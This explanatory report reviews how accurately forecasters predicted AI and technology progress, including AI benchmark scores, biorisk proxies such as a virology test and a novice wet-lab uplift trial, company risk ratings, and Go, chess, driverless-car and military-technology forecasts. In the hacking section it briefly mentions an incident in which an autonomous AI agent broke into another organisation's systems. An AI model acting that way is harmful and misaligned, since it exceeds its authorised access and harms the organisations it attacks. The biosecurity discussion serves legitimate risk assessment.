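The 2025 forecasts were much closer than those from 2021. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted an eighth of the actual one-year improvement on MATH, while the AI Digest respondents predicted between seven-tenths and nearly twice the actual improvement on the four benchmarks in the table. Both groups forecast about a year ahead, so a shorter deadline doesn't explain the difference.

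The 2025 respondents had much more evidence than the 2021 forecasters. MATH was new in 2021, so there were hardly any earlier scores to extrapolate from. By 2025, scores on several benchmarks had gone from low to high in a few years, and some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that scores rise quickly once they start to climb. The respondents had also just seen OpenAI's o3 raise the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

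If forecasters had become more skilled in general, they should also have improved on questions without such a record, but the few examples so far suggest they have not. The panel erred on LiveCodeBench Pro when the best models could solve only one of the hard problems, and on the Millennium Prize problems when AI had solved none. Both errors resemble those forecasters made about MATH and the Olympiad.

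AI Digest respondents who expected slower progress did just as well as the others, so a belief in rapid progress doesn't seem to explain the group's success. Having a recent trend to extend seems a better explanation, at least for benchmarks. It can't be the whole explanation, because the panel had a trend for METR's measure and apparently chose the slower version of it.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did. A higher forecast isn't necessarily more accurate, and people might raise their forecasts after a run of surprises without getting better at forecasting. Different people took part in the AI Digest survey and the earlier contests, so comparing the results can't separate learning from a change of participants. The monthly panel could show whether forecasters are learning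 if it keeps asking the same people about both new and familiar tests.

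## Dangerous AI capabilities: the forecasts that have come due

High scores in mathematics and coding are weak evidence of whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so researchers have asked forecasters about safer substitutes, including a written virology test, a trial of harmless laboratory work, and the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The first sizeable sets of these forecasts came due in 2025. AI passed the virology test more than five years before most forecasters had expected, but far fewer novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI's help than forecasters had predicted.

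### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants answered questions about 13 scenarios in which AI gained a new capability. Most of the experts expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

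*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The test is a set of written questions about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably reached a second threshold too, on questions that require long written answers.

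The published medians are dates rather than probabilities, but if the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance within six years implies about a 6% chance within six months, which gives a squared error of 0.89. The respondents may have had little to extrapolate from, because the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared AI with the virologists only after the forecasts had been collected.

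Participants in the study also estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers.

An expert who learned that AI had passed a written test years ahead of schedule would also expect it to be able to do more by 2028, so the higher figure doesn't mean the experts thought the pass itself would make an epidemic five times as likely. The two figures also imply that an early pass seemed unlikely. If one person held both views, the 0.3% would be a weighted average of the risk with an early pass and the risk without one. Even if the risk without one were zero, that person could give an early pass at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5).

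Since AI did pass the test early, someone who still held those views should now put the risk at 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median answer for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels may have had different views, or the test may have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than it did once AI had passed it.

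Events are unlikely to show which figure is more accurate. A year without such an epidemic is 98.5% likely if the annual risk is 1.5% and 99.7% likely if it is 0.3%, so it would take about 57 years without one to halve the odds in favour of the higher figure.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) separately estimated the annual chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or very small group carrying out an attack. He multiplied the number of people able to make a virus by the share likely to try and the chances of success at later stages. His estimate was 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI became a good laboratory coach and also helped with planning. His 90% range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%, so the low end matched his estimate without such AI.

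Righetti defined a good laboratory coach by the result of a randomised trial rather than a written test. The AI had to enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a certain difficulty.

### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial of roughly this kind in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It measured uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from access to an AI system. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly gave half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet plus versions of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the usual safety filters.

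The participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks that together model how a virus is made. They worked with a harmless virus. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials but no instruction. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of participants would finish all three tasks. The table shows their median forecasts, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

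| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the error for the AI group. If each of the 77 people had a 27% chance of finishing, four or fewer would finish about one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen about one time in 280. The overall forecast for the internet group was not clearly wrong. If each of the 76 people had a 12% chance of finishing, five or fewer would finish about one time in eleven.

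The superforecasters were closest, the biosecurity experts came next, and the virologists were furthest off. But the groups were small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the samples. The order is therefore more likely than not to be real, but it comes from a single trial.

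The virologists mainly overestimated how many novices would succeed at all. Their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, a smaller proportional increase than the superforecasters' medians imply. After years of doing this work, the virologists may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

So few people finished that the trial can't precisely measure AI's effect on the full set of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 that the forecasters' medians imply. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a participant's odds of finishing, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

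The researchers got a more precise estimate by combining the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core set. AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial therefore does not rule out a benefit from AI, though AI clearly did not get a quarter of the novices to the end.

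Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who forecast the trial best had started at 0.18%, but their estimates varied so widely that the difference means little. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the long-run danger.

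### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Timing may explain part of the contrast, since the first panel answered before the o3 result and the second after it. Forecasters who knew that AI could match leading virologists on a written test may have expected too much of it in the laboratory. Forecasters also tend to expect too much of experiments in general. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that they overestimate the effects of interventions in social science.

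Two studies published in February 2026 also provide direct evidence of a gap between tests and practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices using AI were about four times as accurate on written questions and computer problems in biology. Active Site's trial found that AI had no significant effect on finishing the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two studies.

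Hong and colleagues suggest that tests overstate AI's abilities because experts write the questions. An expert knows which details matter and can spot a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. In their trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check for a link. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

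The participants' opinions changed in a way that resembles the forecasters' mistake. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A later analysis casts doubt on the idea that novices failed mainly for lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. One core task began with choosing the right materials, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

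However, many of the 56 had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41% of those who could have succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56. The AI models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

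If better advice had led all 60 to choose correctly, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. They would also still have had to finish the other two core tasks. But the estimate suggests that better models could close part of the gap without any improvement in novices' manual skills.

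Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They warn against relying on inexperience for security, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. Researchers had expected novices to struggle to grow cells, since people usually learn the technique from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it. But very few people in either group finished everything, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

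Tests from 2026 suggest that the gap has not closed. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, which resembles the novices' problem of not knowing what to ask. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative.

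A similarly named but separate test, *LABBench2* (2026), has more realistic tasks than its predecessor and requires written answers instead of multiple choice. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it. Professional researchers also seem to get less help from AI at the laboratory bench than elsewhere, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

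None of these studies repeats the trial of novices, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The closest later study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), reports on Amazon's testing of a model before release. People with little training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks using either the model or ordinary web search, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some AI-assisted plans got expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over web search in only one of the four areas, and it was not biology.

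Trials are slow compared with AI development. METR (2026), in a post by a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial, reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies released four leading models while it was running. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found a similar lag in medicine, where the median randomised trial of AI tested a model released 21 months earlier.

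The trial could also misstate the danger from the models it did test. It may understate how much AI can help people who have more time to learn to use it or extra software built around it. But it may overstate the danger because Active Site spared its participants some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave answers between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. That narrow range would make sense if manual skill were almost the only obstacle. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how often bad advice misled people, the forecasters may have gone from overestimating AI to underestimating it.

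### Forecasting what a company will announce

In its survey at the end of 2024, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The table shows the median probabilities that Epoch AI reports.

| Area | Change | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
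| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | – |

The forecasts on the three resolved questions have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the 30% forecast. Respondents to the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on the forecasting site Metaculus did better on the cybersecurity question, with a combined forecast of 85%, but only eight people answered it.

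These ratings are poor evidence of how accurately people forecast AI's abilities, because each question depended on what OpenAI reported. The company decides which tests to run, how much evidence it needs, and what to do if it can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold. When it first applied the high rating for biology, to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

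That was a reasonable decision. Safeguards take months to build, and METR argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed. But a forecaster could have been right about AI's abilities and wrong about the rating. Someone who thought AI would offer novices little practical help in 2025, and did not expect OpenAI to act before it was sure, would have given a low probability and scored badly.

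Epoch AI concludes instead that respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, seems to have met OpenAI's standard. It adds that this fits the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study. But the early success in that study was AI's own score on a written test, and Active Site found no significant uplift on the core tasks with mid-2025 models. GPT-5.2 might help novices more, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of it.

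Some respondents also misjudged OpenAI's incentives. They thought the company would avoid admitting to a higher risk because doing so could bring more scrutiny, but a company may also raise a rating early to avoid blame if something goes wrong. The 40% forecast on the persuasion question can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

### Hacking

Hacking can be tested more directly because an AI system can do the work itself. Cybench is a set of tasks from professional competitions in which people look for weaknesses in computer programs. The best AI score was 35% at the end of 2024. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected it to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. The respondent's forecast was for a 27-point rise, and the actual rise was 47 points. This was a larger underestimate than on any of the survey's four other benchmarks.

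The few dozen people who explained their answers gave two main reasons. Some thought the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, since good results on a hacking test might alarm regulators. Their answers therefore depended on both how skilled they thought AI would be and whether they expected companies to publish the evidence. The companies did publish it this time, but someone who gave a low figure because they expected otherwise may still have judged AI's skill accurately.

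Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. On Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained it. The average over the survey's seven numerical questions was about 77%, so respondents were only slightly overconfident overall. They did worst on AI companies' revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

Competition tasks differ from real attacks because their designers guarantee there is a weakness to find. But by the summer of 2026 there was also evidence from outside the tests. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, an Institute for Security and Technology interview about its survey, refers to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous AI agent broke into another organisation's systems. One break-in doesn't show how often an agent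 would succeed. But the agent did not need a novice to understand its advice and carry it out by hand, so the gap between tests and practice that Active Site found may be much smaller in hacking.

No set of 2026 hacking forecasts has been scored yet. AI Digest's new survey for 2026 covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its forecasts run to the end of December.

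## Which kinds of forecaster did better

No kind of forecaster did best on every technology. Researchers, company leaders and superforecasters all made large errors, and the direction of the error depended more on the technology than on who made the forecast. In the table, "too slow" means the event came sooner or the result was better than the group expected.

| Technology | Who forecast | Expected progress | Rough size of error | Gave probabilities? |
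|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and Newell, 1957 | Too fast | 30 years | No |
| Chess | 43 computer scientists and players, 1989 | Too slow | 3 years (median) | No |
| Go | Programmers and researchers, 2007–2014 | Mostly too slow | 1 to 24 years | No |
| Protein structure | One competitor, 2018 | Too slow | 2 years | No |
| Driverless cars | Company leaders, 2012–2019 | Too fast | About 5 years or more for most | No |
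| Breaking RSA-2048 | 46 quantum experts, 2021 | Not yet clear | 2–9% given to an event that did not happen within five years | Yes |
| 32 AI tasks | AI researchers, 2016 | Too slow on writing, code and mathematics, too fast on games and robots | At least 25 years for the Putnam contest | Yes |
| AI test scores | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Too slow | 10% and 25% on average given to what happened | Yes |
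| Green hydrogen | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Too fast | Expected 60% and 47% of the actual cost | Medians reported |
| Written virology test | 46 experts and 22 generalists, 2025 | Too slow | More than 5 years | Median dates reported |
| Novices in a laboratory with AI | Superforecasters and virologists | Too fast | Expected 16% and 40% to finish, and 5% did | Expected shares |

Forecasters mostly overestimated progress in technologies that have to work in the physical world and underestimated it in software. Simon's chess forecast and the 2016 forecasts for video games are exceptions.

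The table doesn't show which groups forecast better, because most of them answered different questions. The chess players of 1989 could extrapolate from two decades of program ratings, while a car executive in 2016 had no long record of driverless services to work from. A fair comparison requires asking different people the same questions.

### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study of this kind was about politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later tournaments produced the first superforecasters, collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years, starting in the mid-1980s. UnHerd (2019) quotes a description of the project as having 284 experts, averaging more than 12 years' experience, and 82,361 probability estimates. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay Tetlock co-wrote, puts the number of predictions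 at about 28,000.

Both figures probably describe the same answers. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins writes that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert gave a probability to each outcome, so 82,361 probabilities would come from about 27,450 answers.

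The experts were overconfident. Events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The average expert was slightly more accurate than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance, and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. Specialists were no better in their own field than outside it.

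Collins points out that the experts did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, although people often cite these results as proof that expertise is worthless. Tetlock had also chosen hard questions with sensible options. The experts would have easily beaten random guessing if some options had been absurd, such as economic growth of a million per cent.

The experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big theory hedgehogs, and those who combined many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When a result surprised them, foxes made 59% of the change in belief that their own earlier probabilities required, while hedgehogs made 19%. If they should have gone from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone to about 52% and a typical hedgehog to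 about 64%.

When Tetlock averaged each group's forecasts, the hedgehogs' average was about as accurate as the foxes' and beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs believed in different theories, so their extreme errors partly cancelled out. An adviser's style of thinking therefore matters more to someone who relies on that adviser alone than to someone who takes the median of a large, varied panel. But if everyone on the panel believes that AI will advance quickly, averaging can't correct that belief.

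The programmer Dan Luu found a similar pattern among well-known futurists, many of whom applied one idea to everything. Luu put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, Michio Kaku's at 3% and Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Forecasters with deep knowledge of their subject did better, but Luu had picked them from memory as people with good records, so the comparison favours them. The grades also depend heavily on the grader. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, citing the same list of predictions that Luu graded at 7%.

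### Superforecasters against experts

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) found no separate group of superforecasters in the study behind the common belief that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30%. The study compared the prediction market of the analysts, who had classified information, with a combined forecast from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The method for combining forecasts gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%.

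When the forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and their simple average did notably worse. At least part of their famous advantage therefore came from how their forecasts were combined. Technicalities and Yagudin were confident that good forecasters beat the public and simple statistical models, but found surprisingly few studies that compared them with experts. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts was unpublished, and it found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well, which matches the result of the 2022 tournament.

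### Twenty years away

The most cited comparison of expert and non-expert forecasts of human-level AI rests on a mistake. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when such AI would arrive. It reported that the 62 by experts looked just like the 33 by non-experts.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala's public data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that showed how each person reached a date, and 62 was the number of predictions based on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Rodney Brooks, Kurzweil and at least three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession.

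| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Of the groups, the people trying to build general AI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or people who think general AI is close may be more likely to work on it. The predictions don't show which explanation is right, because human-level AI had not arrived and nobody's date could be confirmed.

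Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings doesn't depend on who was an expert. In 34 of the 95 predictions, human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, whatever year the person was writing in. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but far enough away that the researcher's career will end before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. The data did not support a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

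A forecaster who says every year that a milestone is twenty years away will be exactly right once, twenty years before it happens. Which of two groups looks more accurate can therefore depend on when they were asked.

### Military technology in 2020

Good tests of long-range forecasts are rare. A new experiment would take at least ten years to produce results, so researchers usually grade old predictions instead, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 to 1 for how far it had come true. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and tested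 it, offered it for sale or put it into use.

The average grade was 0.76, which is impressive for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. In an earlier study, Fye and colleagues found only 14% of long-range technology forecasts successful, but they used a stricter rule. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could be off by at most six years.

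Which Go forecasters were right depends on the scoring rule. Six people predicted when a program would beat a top player. Under Fye's rule, Hsu and Yamashita were right and the other four were wrong. If a forecast instead counts as correct whenever the technology exists by the stated year, Hut's "hundred years" is correct, and only Yamashita, who was one year too early, is wrong.

Kott and Perconti's method therefore mostly detects the errors of forecasters who expected progress too soon. They acknowledge not counting technologies that nobody predicted. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, graded the statements roughly two years before 2020, and declined to say which forecaster did best.

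Their clearest result is that accuracy varied by subject. The 38 statements about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. They cite a similar review by Richard Albright of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the rest. Albright suggested that steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967.

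### A lean or a skill?

In 2022 the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI tests and green technology, and they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. In the laboratory trial, the virologists expected more success than the superforecasters and were less accurate. A habit of expecting more success everywhere would produce all three results without any skill.

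A more optimistic forecaster can get a better Brier score without being any better at telling which events will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability p to every event on a list, and a share b of the events happen. The Brier score is then (p − b)² + b(1 − b). If two people forecast this way, the one whose p is closer to b scores better, so the more optimistic one does better whenever b is above the midpoint between their probabilities. The experts gave Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. If each group had given that same probability to every item on a long list of AI milestones, the experts would have scored better as long as more than about 5.5% of the milestones were reached.

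The same people need to forecast both events that happen and events that don't before we can tell their skill from a general tendency to predict yes or no. In an invented example, three forecasters predict whether each of ten milestones will be reached by a deadline, and five are.

| Forecaster | Answer for the five reached | Answer for the five not reached | Score on the five reached | Score on all ten |
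|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana, who expects fast progress everywhere | 70% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Otto, who expects slow progress everywhere | 30% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Mei, who can tell the milestones apart | 70% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

On the full list of milestones, Hana does no better than Otto. She looks as good as Mei only when we count just the milestones that were reached. Mei's advantage is in resolution, the part of the Brier score that a forecaster can't improve by leaning the same way on every question.

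In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts could be scored in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that the specialists did better, with a Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the generalists. Calibration error was tiny in both groups, at 0.002 for the specialists and 0.003 for the generalists, but the specialists' resolution was 0.046 compared with 0.023. Nearly all of their advantage therefore came from knowing which countries were more likely to declare themselves nuclear powers.

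The specialists' advantage also lasted. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, scored forecasters on how often they ranked a country that acquired nuclear weapons above one that did not. Over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 out of 1 and generalists 0.89. But when Tetlock asked which borders would change, specialists in that subject did no better than anyone else.

These results suggest that expertise can help people forecast in some subjects, but they rest on very little data. The nuclear study had 15 specialists across the two rounds, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Participants answered quickly on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero.

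Nobody has comparable evidence for AI. Getting it would require forecasts of milestones in both fast and slow parts of the field, such as mathematics and household robots. A skilled forecaster would give high probabilities for mathematics and low ones for robots, while someone who expects fast or slow progress across the board would give similar probabilities for both. The AI researchers of 2016 did roughly the opposite of the skilled forecaster, which helps explain why their overall score barely beat a constant guess.

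There is also some evidence that experts don't always lean the same way. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage long software tasks sooner than experts did. Each study also used different experts, so a shared lean would have to come from something like professional enthusiasm. In Tetlock's main study, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, as one would expect if a lean helps on some questions and hurts on others.

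### Company leaders

The same doubt applies to company leaders. Those who promised driverless cars by 2020 were far too early, but leaders who made similarly bold forecasts about AI have sometimes been closer than academics. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. A year earlier, AI researchers had given AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematics problem by around 2050. Amodei was much closer on mathematics, but he gave no probability, and AI had still not written a bestselling novel.

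Leaders of both kinds of company had reasons to sound confident in front of investors. A tendency to predict early dates would explain why they were wrong about cars but closer on AI.

But AI company leaders also know things that outsiders don't. DeepMind's head could see AlphaGo's latest results before the match with Lee, and OpenAI knew what it had spent on GPT-4. Luu thinks Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders were "uncannily" good at judging which technologies would matter, partly because so much information flowed into the company. However, the dates they gave were too vague to score.

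Executives at self-driving car companies also had inside information, but it helped them less. They could see how well their cars drove on familiar roads, but the remaining obstacles were rare situations, regulators and public trust. Inside knowledge is probably most useful when a laboratory can reach the threshold by itself, as with a test score, and less useful when reaching it depends on conditions outside the laboratory.

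### Platforms and AI systems as forecasters

Online forecasting platforms combine the opinions of anyone who wants to take part. The Foresight Exchange's forecast on computer Go and the Metaculus survey's forecast on OpenAI's cybersecurity rating both scored well, but two questions are too few to judge how accurate platforms are about AI.

By 2026 the strongest competitors on these platforms included AI systems. People had also tried to forecast when AI would reach the threshold of matching top human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen 1 to 2. In February 2026 the institute's expert panel expected AI to overtake top forecasters "within the next few years", according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.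 In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several models from superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. If that counts as matching them, Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and had little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It also points out that the AI is given the current prediction-market price for some benchmark questions. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

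*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, by August, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the prices. This weakens the case that the AI systems had added much insight of their own, but the superforecasters' median had not reliably beaten the prices either.

Metaculus has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions each season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In the table, a score of zero would mean the professionals and the team of AI systems did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

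| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap was far too small to be statistically significant. The four most accurate individuals were still human. The AI team contained only the top ten systems, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1, so including the rest lowered the score. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition late that August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

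Most of these questions have answers within months, and many concern prices, elections or other subjects with a long record. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to find out how quickly AI's accuracy falls as questions become less familiar. Technology thresholds that are years away are hard to forecast because there may be no market price to copy or trend to extend. Researchers can't simply test today's models on AlphaGo or the Olympiad, because the models' training data includes the results.

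AI systems could still help to show whether a forecaster is skilled or just tends to expect fast or slow progress. One model can forecast hundreds of milestones in fast and slow fields on the same day, which few experts would have time to do. But if most of a model's training text about AI is old, its forecasts could repeat the low expectations of the people who wrote that text.

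## How the way of asking changes the answer

A forecast depends on how the question is asked as well as on who answers it. In surveys of AI researchers, changing a question's wording has moved the predicted date for much the same event by decades. Researchers can see this effect as soon as the answers come in, but may have to wait years to learn which wording produced better forecasts.

### Dates or probabilities

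A fixed-probability question asks for the year by which a threshold has a given chance of being crossed, while a fixed-year question asks for the chance that it will be crossed by a given year. Both are about how that chance grows over time, so someone with a settled view should give matching answers.

In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent who answered with dates gave human-level AI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent who answered with probabilities gave it only 30%, AI Impacts reports. For an AI-written song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the chances given for the next 10 years were 50% and 27.5%. The same effect appeared in 2023, when respondents put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away under one form of the question and 34 years away under the other.

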